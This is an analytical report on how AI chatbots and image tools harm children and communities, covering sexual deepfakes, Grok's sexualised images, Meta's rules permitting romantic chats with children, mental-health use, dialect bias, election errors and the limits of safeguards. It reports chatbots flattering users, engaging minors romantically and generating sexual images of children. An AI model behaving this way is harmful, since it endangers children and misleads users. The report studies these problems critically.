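In 11 countries that UNICEF studied, about 1.2 million children said someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit fakes within the past year. This is probably the best available estimate of how many children AI has harmed sexually, but it covers only one of three problems. Chatbots also have romantic or sexual conversations with children, and nobody has measured how often. And adults use AI to make child sexual abuse material. Watchdogs confirm thousands of these files a year but don't know how many they miss.

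Chatbot companies are clearly responsible for what their chatbots write to children, but not for all of the images, since many come from other software, such as "nudify" apps built to make fake nudes.

### Romantic and sexual conversations

On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that set rules for the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story in Global News.

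Meta acknowledged that the document was real, called the passage an error, and changed it only after Reuters found it. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company that the passage was inexplicable, given that Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had reportedly approved the document. Some reviewers may have missed the passage, since the document also covered other subjects, such as false medical information and racist arguments, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records and give the relevant ones to Congress. The 44 attorneys general sent their letter to AI companies the same month.

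A rule like this could affect children through training, because raters who believe flirting with a 13-year-old is acceptable have no reason to give flirtatious replies a low score.

But the rules show only what Meta was willing to accept. Neither they nor the other evidence shows how many children had such conversations. The SAFE-Teen audit used simulated teens, and the keystroke data from real children's devices leave out the chatbots' replies. One in six young chatbot users said they had seen something unsuitable for their age, but they could have meant violence or swearing.

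Researchers also don't know how much harm these conversations do. A chatbot can't meet a child in person, so the danger differs from that of an adult who grooms children online. But it might teach a 12-year-old that it is normal for someone who sounds grown-up to talk to her this way, which could make a real abuser's approach seem less strange. This is plausible but unproved, and testing it would require following children for years.

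### Grok and the pictures on X

On December 29, 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let people alter photos of real people with Grok, the chatbot built into X and made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users soon produced large numbers of sexualised images, mostly of women but some of children. According to Newswav, X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app could still produce such images after these changes.

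The best-known estimate comes from CCDH, the campaign group that audited ChatGPT in 2025. As The New York Times (2026) described, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced over about 11 days, and identified 101 of them as sexualised images of children. Grok had made about 4.6 million images in that time, so the estimated total is

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The sample was random, so the extrapolation itself is sound. Sampling error alone means the true total could plausibly be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

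Judging who is a child is a bigger source of uncertainty. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH used AI to help classify the sample, and 12,995 of the images were sexualised. If CCDH mistook one in 1,000 of the adults in those images for a child, about 13 of the 101 would be errors. It may also have missed some children, especially older teenagers.

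The 23,000 figure counts images, and users could alter one girl's photo many times, so it is not a count of children. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than illegal abuse material. Scaling the figure up to a full year would be a mistake because it covers a short burst of interest in a new feature that X then restricted.

The Times separately analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, using two AI models and checking a selection by hand. But it looked for sexualised images of women, so its results can't confirm the figure for children.

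Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report from LexisNexis. In February 2025, Britain had already proposed a law against tools for generating child abuse images. Adapting an AI model for that purpose is now a crime there. Such a law is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because its makers didn't design it for abuse.

### How many children find fakes of themselves

UNICEF, the UN agency for children, estimated in *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been depicted in sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some countries, 1 in 25 said that someone had made such a deepfake of them. UNICEF calculated the total from each country's rate, the number of children there and the share who use the internet.

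In a sample of 1,000, a rate of 1 in 25 (4%) means about 40 children, so the true national rate could easily be 3% or 5%. The total also depends heavily on the countries with the most children. In a country with 50 million children online, an error of one percentage point would change the total by half a million.

UNICEF describes the figure as "at least" 1.2 million. Children can't report images they don't know about, which would make it too low. But it could also be too high, because some may have reported a fake they had only heard rumours about or one made without AI.

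In September 2026, UNICEF published a new estimate of 1.1 million. It covers only nine countries, according to Polskie Radio, so it doesn't mean the problem is shrinking. The wider study covered countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe, so we can't infer the rate in the United States or Britain from either figure.

#### Fakes made by classmates

The person who makes a fake is often another child. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the US reporting centre for online child abuse. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* reports cases across the country in which people, often classmates, use nudify apps to make and spread fake nude images. The report doesn't say how many schools or pupils have been affected.

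In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a confidential service run by the charity Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse material and works to remove it. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) found that 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images the child believed were fake, roughly double the rate in 2025, when there were 397 in the whole year.

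Part of that rise may be due to better awareness, since children have only been able to mark an image as fake since 2025. Some of the images they mark as fake may also have been edited without AI. Analysts confirmed that the material in 268 of the 420 reports met the legal definition of abuse imagery, but the judgement that it was fake was the child's.

The number of reports is surely far below the number of children affected. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes*, which covers all sexual abuse involving technology, found that victims or others reported less than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline. If the same rate applied in Britain, the 420 reports would represent more than 42,000 cases. This figure is only an illustration, because the study didn't include Britain and Report Remove may be easier to use than other helplines.

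### Why a fake image does real harm

A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her can't prove to each of them that it is fake, and some may not care. NCMEC lists harassment, bullying and emotional harm among the consequences. The NSPCC, the British children's charity that runs Childline, says children who call about such images are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn.

Fakes also make blackmail easier. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send someone a nude picture, and the person then made a fake one and used it to demand real ones. Telling children never to send such pictures therefore no longer fully protects them. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after someone blackmailed them for money over sexual images, though it doesn't say whether any of those images were fake.

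UNICEF found that children who had suffered any kind of sexual abuse involving technology were four times as likely as other children to have suicidal thoughts or behaviours, and four times as likely to harm themselves. We can't apply those figures directly to AI fakes, which are only one kind of abuse in the study. The abuse may not explain the whole difference either, since offenders may target children who are already lonely or distressed.

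### Abuse material made by adults

The IWF's figures on AI-generated material can show almost any trend from 2024 to 2025, depending on what it counts.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | 154% more |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | about 35% fewer |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | 14% more |

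The number of reports comes from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the number of videos from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The two approximate figures for 2024 are calculated from the 14% rise reported in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

The growth in videos is the most worrying change, although any increase from a starting count of 13 looks enormous as a multiple. The apparent fall in still images is probably weak evidence of how many exist. One person can generate a large set of images of the same child, so a few discoveries can change a year's total.

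Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF confirmed 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 12,600, which is also well above the 2024 figure. The number of images that analysts find therefore seems to be growing, but less steadily than a comparison with 2025 alone would suggest.

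AI-generated images still made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true share could be higher, because many fakes now look like ordinary photographs, and analysts often recognise one only because they already know the victim it depicts.

AI-generated sexual images of children can harm real children. Offenders use old pictures of abuse victims to make new ones, so someone who escaped her abuser years ago may learn that new images of her are circulating. Even when an image shows no real child, police may spend time looking for one. The IWF says that such material makes viewers more likely to abuse children in person. This is harder to establish, because people who look for it may already be more likely to offend.

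The IWF has also found AI-generated abuse images on chatbot services that encourage users to act out the abuse of children. It's unclear how many people use these services.

### How 1.5 million reports misled the public

American companies must report any child abuse material they find on their services to NCMEC. The reports that companies and the public linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. This more than 300-fold rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that the number of AI-generated abuse images grew as much.

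Most of the reports did not involve AI-generated images. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of them after scanning data it planned to use to train AI models. NCMEC divides the 2025 reports roughly as follows, and each figure is a minimum.

| Subject of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
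| Users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users who tried to make it | 30,000 |
| Other use of AI with an existing abuse file | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 |

About three-quarters of the reports came from scans of training data, and only about one in 200 clearly involved a user who had made or possessed AI-generated material.

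The confusion began with a form that let companies tick the same "Generative AI" box whether they had found a new AI-generated image or an old photograph in training data, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The Times added a correction the next day, but according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, it still didn't explain that most of the reports concerned training data.

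In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's 380,000 reports involved AI-generated material. Amazon had compared its data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It accepted loose matches to avoid missing anything, so many of the matches were false. Its reports included neither the files nor enough information for police to act on. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024 (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

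Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but NCMEC's later figures suggest that something did increase. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received between 330,000 and 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, at least five times as many as in all of 2024. Some of the growth may be due to companies searching more thoroughly or ticking the AI box on the reporting form more often. NCMEC only added that box in October 2023, which helps explain why that year's count was so low.

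The number of reports also differs from the number of victims or new images, partly because companies often report copies of the same file. Of the 29.4 million images they sent NCMEC in 2025, 48% were unique, as were 28% of the videos. Pictures of one child have appeared in NCMEC's files more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Other reports concern a failed attempt to make an image, so there may be no new image.

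NCMEC has better figures for both. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had labelled only about 11,000. So although the companies' reports greatly exaggerated the problem in one way, the companies also left most of the AI-generated files unlabelled. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material. The true total is certainly higher, because this count includes only children who have been identified.

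NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed form but would still depend on what companies chose to tell it. By early 2026, it had seen significant improvements in reports from Amazon and xAI. The totals will still be hard to interpret, because they rise when a company starts checking its training data and leave out companies that never check.

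## Which communities bear more of the harm?

Teenagers who are lonely, short of food or from ethnic minorities seem more likely than others to turn to chatbots for emotional support, and chatbots seem to work less well in many languages other than English. These findings suggest that some communities face more risk, but they don't show that those communities suffer more harm, because researchers have mostly measured who uses chatbots and how well chatbots reply, not what happens to people afterwards. Chatbots can also affect people who have never used one, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology because of what a chatbot told the user.

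### Who turns to chatbots for support

The most detailed evidence comes from the survey of students in England, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026). It covers 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, who answered at school between February and May 2025. Only 662 of them (2.7%) had used a general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT for mental health support in the past year. The table shows which students were more likely to have done so, after the researchers adjusted for the other things they measured.

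| Group | Odds of having used AI for support, relative to the comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 3.3 times | 2.6 to 4.0 |
| "Other" ethnic group | 3.3 times | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| Trans or gender diverse | 2.2 times | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Often short of food | 1.9 times | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Often lonely | 1.6 times | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Had ever self-harmed | 1.4 times | 1.1 to 1.8 |

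Students from every ethnic minority had higher odds of using AI this way than White students. The relative differences were large, but this use was still uncommon. If 2% of White students had used AI this way, 3.3 times the odds would mean that about 6% of Asian students had.

The survey doesn't explain the differences. A chatbot might appeal to a boy who fears that a school counsellor would tell his parents, or to a girl who has been on a waiting list for months. Ethnicity doesn't lead to this kind of use everywhere. In Bradford, a northern English city with a large South Asian population, about three-quarters of adolescents had used generative AI, mainly for schoolwork and rarely for social purposes, according to *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*. They didn't trust its answers much, but most didn't regularly check them.

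Of the students in England who had used AI for support and rated it, 55.9% found it helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% unhelpful. Nine in ten found it helpful in the American RAND survey, but that survey offered "somewhat helpful" and no neutral answer, so a teenager with a lukewarm opinion would probably have counted as satisfied there and as neutral in England.

About 63% of the English users wanted more support than they had received. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that AI may be meeting some of the need for support but not all of it. The odds of wanting more were about twice as high among users who had self-harmed or were often lonely. But the question covered support of every kind, and nearly half of the users had also used health or social care services, so some of them may have been disappointed with those services rather than with ChatGPT. The figure would be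 easier to interpret alongside one for equally distressed students who hadn't used AI.

The researchers conclude that AI supplemented other support rather than replacing it, because 92.1% of users had also used some other source. Excluding other online sources, 83.5% had help from family, friends, school, the community or formal services. Only 52 students, about one in 460 of everyone surveyed, had relied on AI alone. A bad reply could be especially dangerous for them, but they were too few for the researchers to analyse separately.

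The results may not apply to England as a whole. The schools weren't a random sample and were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and a quarter of the students who agreed to take part never reached the question about AI. That question listed AI among sources of support, which may have produced a lower rate than asking students what they use AI for. The survey is from early 2025, so the rate has probably risen since.

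In the RAND survey, Black respondents were no more likely than White respondents to have asked a chatbot for emotional advice. Among those who had asked, the odds of asking at least monthly were more than five times as high for Black respondents as for White respondents. This result is based on only 16 Black users, and the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 20.7, so the true difference could be anywhere from modest to very large. McBain and colleagues suggest that Black young people may have less access to professionals or find them less responsive, but they didn't test either explanation.

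### Languages and dialects

Safeguards may protect a child less well in Bengali than in English. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) notes that good clinical data are common in English but rare in many other languages, and cites research in which models performed worse in languages such as Bengali. Arif and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested answers to children's questions in Urdu.

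*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) tested how well language models translate crisis messages and rate their urgency. Translation quality dropped sharply in languages with little training data. The models also gave the same scenario very different urgency ratings depending on the language, while people's ratings stayed consistent. If a chatbot made the same mistake with a suicidal teenager, the language she wrote in could determine whether it referred her to a crisis line.

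That last step is a guess, since the messages were about emergencies such as disease outbreaks, not self-harm. The study also focused on models that aid organisations can download and run themselves, which may be weaker than the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini. But even the best current models often miss indirect signs of suicide risk, and these signs may be even harder to recognise in a language whose expressions for despair rarely appear in the training data.

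*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) tested how well models detect depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai. The researchers described it as the first evaluation of leading models on mental health data in several languages. They included machine-translated data because translation is much cheaper than collecting new examples, but a translated test can miss things that people say only in their own language. Even a model that detects suicidal thoughts may reply badly to them.

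An overall failure rate can hide higher failure rates in some languages. Suppose a chatbot misses 5% of clear statements of suicidal intent in English and 15% in other languages, and that 90% of such statements are in English. The overall rate would be 6%, close to the English rate, although speakers of other languages would face three times the risk of having a statement missed. A company that publishes only the overall rate might not notice the difference.

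Speakers of some dialects could also bear more of the harm. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English, and asked the models to judge the writers. The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder trials they chose the death penalty more often for its speakers. But when asked about Black people directly, the newer models were fairly positive. Training had apparently improved what the models said about race without removing their prejudice about dialect.

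Those models are now old, and the study didn't test how they replied to anyone in distress. Auditors could test this by sending a chatbot the same plea for help in two dialects, or with and without a mention that the writer is deaf or autistic. If the replies differed in warmth, or in how often they suggested a crisis line, that would be direct evidence of unequal protection.

### Quarrels and the people on the other side of them

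When a chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel, it may harm someone else. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss their own conflicts with a chatbot, and found that a sycophantic one made them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

The effects were larger in the team's other experiment, in which 804 people read about an imaginary quarrel and then a single reply from a chatbot. Participants answered as if they were the person asking for advice, whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read a flattering reply rated themselves about two points higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and about 1.4 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. People may be easier to sway about an imaginary quarrel than about one of their own.

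In 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 people. For the real quarrels, the "single interaction" they describe was an eight-round conversation.

One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI made little difference to the results, and they conclude that anyone can be susceptible. If so, vulnerable groups may not bear much more of this harm than others, although a girl with only one close friend has more to lose from an unrepaired quarrel.

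The damage could add up when both people in a quarrel ask a chatbot for advice. Suppose each of two friends has a 50% chance of apologising, whatever the other does, so that neither apologises in 25% of quarrels. If flattery lowers each friend's chance to 45%, neither apologises in about 30% of quarrels, which is a fifth more. These numbers are invented, because the experiments measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they apologised.

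The experiments compared two kinds of chatbot, so they can't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than asking a friend or nobody. Across the 11 models the team tested, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. But the human responses came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columns, which may be blunter than a best friend would be. A friend at the same school, though, may know the other person and have reasons to want peace.

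### The lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five children aged 11 to 13. Another 27 people were injured, according to CP24 (2026). OpenAI had earlier closed the shooter's ChatGPT account, but she evaded the ban with a second account. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had considered alerting the police months before the attack but decided not to.

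British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) describes the allegations. The province says that OpenAI's reviewers recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province says in its filing. It also accuses OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when its protections were inadequate and unenforced. No court had tested these allegations when the province announced the suit.

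In a short statement responding to the allegations, OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement, but it didn't address the specific claims. Sam Altman had already written that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", which is not an admission that alerting them would have prevented the attack.

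OpenAI argues that the suits victims and their families filed in California belong in Canada because they raise questions about British Columbia's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. It also argues that many of the witnesses, and much of the evidence about what caused the attack, are beyond the reach of a California court, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, says the province sued in the United States because that is where OpenAI decided not to call the police.

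The province's main claim differs from the Raines' because it concerns what OpenAI knew and failed to do, so it can be true even if ChatGPT had no influence on the shooter. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had no warning to pass on, so its silence made nothing worse than if the product had not existed. But calling the police might have saved eight lives.

Whether a call would have worked depends on what the shooter had written and what the police could lawfully have done about it. The province asked OpenAI for the conversations and says the company refused. Until a court or the company releases them, outsiders also can't judge whether ChatGPT encouraged the attack, discouraged it or did neither.

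A duty to report would also harm communities. Police would visit some people who were only writing fiction or venting anger, and teenagers who distrust the police might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts.

### Wrong answers about voting

If a chatbot gives people the wrong deadline for registering to vote, their whole community may have less say in an election. An NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), covered a test of seven chatbots by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises McQue's report, 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled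 a voter, for example about a deadline or the day of the vote.

Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If the testers asked every chatbot the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. So 13.9% isn't the risk a typical voter faces, particularly as far more people use ChatGPT than Claude.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because some of the testing used the interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. Anthropic also said that only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September asked whom or what to vote for. Asking how to register is a different kind of request, so that figure is more relevant to political influence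 than to these errors. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

NPR also tested five chatbots by pressing them to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, four gave lists to both an invented liberal voter and an invented conservative one. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to produce a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

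Two other tests of election answers had very different results. States United published one in *AI and Elections* (2026). The company Forum AI ran the other, which Bloomberg Government reported in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Reported by | Date | Chatbots | Questions | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google AI | How to vote, and who is standing | 8.2% and 6.9% |
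| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | How to vote, and who is standing | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Elections as a news topic | Nearly 36% |
| McQue | October 2026 | Seven chatbots | Voting logistics | 13.9% |

The 0% is less impressive than it looks. Partway through the second round, Google AI began answering many election questions with a bare list of links, which left little text that could be wrong. ChatGPT kept writing full answers and made no errors that the testers could verify, but it often left things out, mentioning the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers.

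An error rate also means little unless we know what voters would have found elsewhere. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. An expert interviewed for the article said a teacher would be delighted if students did that well with an ordinary search engine.

None of these tests followed real voters, so they don't show that anyone lost their vote. If people did, they were most likely those with nobody to correct the mistake, such as new citizens or first-time voters whose parents don't vote. A mistake about one district could also affect it much more than its neighbours, because many people may get the same wrong answer from one model. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

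### When the alternative is no help at all

The best argument against treating heavy use as a sign of harm is that the people who rely on chatbots most may also benefit most from them. Bockting and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people lack adequate mental health care. They also cite a review of trials that found that older digital treatments, including chatbots that choose from prepared replies, work for common mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries.

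*Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, describes people turning to AI because other help is expensive or scarce. In China, nearly half of the young people who answered a survey on a social platform had discussed their mental health with a chatbot, though people who answer such surveys are likely to be unusually keen on technology. The brief also reports rising use across Africa, including in Kenya, which has only about 100 psychiatrists, but it acknowledges that there are no robust data yet on how many people use AI this way.

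A chatbot can work less well for one community than for another and still help the first community more. Suppose we rate the quality of support from 0 to 10. An English-speaking boy with a good counsellor might get support worth 8 from her and 6 from a chatbot, so he would lose 2 points by replacing her with the chatbot. A girl who speaks Bengali and has nobody to talk to might go from 0 to 4 with a worse version of the same chatbot. The unequal quality is still unfair to her and a good reason to improve the Bengali version, but taking the chatbot away would leave her without that support.

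The argument fails if the chatbot is worse than nothing. That is most likely in a crisis, when a missed warning or a bad suggestion can't be undone. The older treatments that Bockting and colleagues cite used replies their designers had written in advance. Their success is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model that composes its own replies is safe in a language its developers have barely tested.

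The evidence is thinnest for low-income countries, where the stakes may be highest. The most detailed surveys of young people who seek support from chatbots come from the United States, Canada and England, and most of the lawsuits are American. Even in rich countries, surveys can miss people who may bear more of the harm. RAND surveyed young people online and only in English, which excluded anyone who might need a chatbot because they don't speak English well.

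UNICEF's 11-country survey about deepfakes shows that better surveys are feasible. A similar survey could ask young people whether they have confided in a chatbot, in which language, who else they could have told, and what they did after it replied.

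## Do safeguards and age limits reduce the harm?

Some safeguards have made chatbots' replies safer, but nobody seems to have shown that any safeguard, age limit or law has reduced the number of children who come to harm. Saha and colleagues matched the risks in their 100 studies with possible countermeasures and found that, for most of the risks, researchers had proposed remedies but built few of them and tested even fewer.

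### Changing how the model replies

A company can retrain its model to answer difficult messages better. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, whose tasks included writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% after the update, depending on the subject.

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall on hard cases, judged by clinicians | Hard cases that met OpenAI's standards, judged by software |
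|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two measures compared it with an earlier version of GPT-5. That may be why the clinicians saw the smallest improvement. Alternatively, the software may have applied the same definitions OpenAI used to train the model, and the model may have learned to satisfy them in ways that clinicians value less. The clinicians still saw a clear improvement, and their measure depends least on OpenAI's definitions.

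The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, while two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Such disagreement usually obscures a difference between two models rather than creating one, so it isn't a strong reason to doubt that the replies improved. But the 91% is less precise than it looks, since other experts might have set a different standard.

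Reducing the number of undesired replies may not reduce injuries. Suppose that 95 of every 100 undesired replies leave out a recommended step and the other five give dangerous advice. An update that fixed 65 of the omissions would cut undesired replies by 65% but might prevent hardly any injuries, while one that fixed only the five dangerous replies would cut them by just 5% and could prevent far more injuries.

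Outside tests suggest that the improvement is real but narrow. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. The SAFE-Teen audit found a similar gap in 2026 models, which missed indirect signs of suicide risk in about half of the audit's scenarios. OpenAI reported that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, while Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT became less safe as conversations went on. The two tests used different conversations, so both results could be right.

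### Why most alarms would be false

A company can also run software that looks for users at risk and alerts someone. This is much harder than it sounds, because so few users are at risk at any one time. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Suppose also that the detector is right 99% of the time, both about people at risk and about everyone else. For a million users, the results would be:

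| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,485 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

Only 1,485 of the 11,470 flagged users, or 13%, would be at risk. The detector wrongly flags only one in 100 users who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber correct flags by almost seven to one. The flag is still informative, since a flagged user is 86 times as likely to be at risk as the average user.

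Real detectors are probably worse than this. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best available system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI.

Whether 13% is good enough depends on what the detector's flag triggers. It does very little harm to show a crisis line's number to seven people who don't need it in order to reach one who does, but wrongly alerting a parent does more. If the roughly 12 million American teens on ChatGPT all had accounts linked to a parent's, this detector would send about 138,000 alerts a week, 120,000 of them false. If its mistakes were random, a teenager who was never at risk would have a 41% chance of setting off at least one alert in a year.

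A false alarm might start a useful conversation, or it might reveal to a violent father what his daughter has been writing about him. OpenAI has said it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

Sending the police is more drastic still. LAist reported in 2025 that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considers conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Planned attacks on other people, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, are far rarer than suicidal plans. If one user in a million were planning an attack, the same detector would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each attacker, so a person would have to review the flags before anyone called the police.

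A company can avoid most false alarms by waiting until its detector flags someone a second time. If the detector's mistakes in different weeks were unrelated, the people it flagged twice would include 1,470 who were at risk and about 100 who were not, so 94% of its double alarms would be real. In practice its mistakes would be related, because a girl who writes murder mysteries could set it off every week. Waiting is also dangerous if a teenager's first message about suicide is about that same night.

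### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that turn on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI promised stronger limits on conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance, homework help that guides students instead of giving answers, and new alerts to parents about eating disorders.

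The most detailed test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute, part of Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. It rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026), which makes its harsh rating somewhat more credible.

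#### Alerts to parents

In one test, the institute created more than a dozen teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then spent between a few minutes and an hour posing as teenagers in crisis, such as a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. No parent account received an alert.

OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, because accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute replied that it had linked some accounts for longer, but it didn't say how many. If there were six such accounts, getting no alerts from them would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 39%.

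The longer tests are more informative. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from one linked account, including 251 that child psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant crisis help. The parent account received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. In a similar test before the launch, two alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious message.

The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. A system that waits for a second sign to avoid false alarms would behave this way. But the institute didn't send the same messages from accounts that differed only in their history, so its conclusion remains a guess. If it's right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could have little protection the first time she mentions suicide.

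The institute also notes that some mental health apps for teens phone a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit message. Those apps have an easier task because a larger share of their users are at risk. If 5% of users were at risk, about 84% of the people flagged by the detector in the example above would actually be at risk.

#### Replies to teenagers in crisis

The institute compared ChatGPT's replies to 201 messages that warranted crisis help.

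| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

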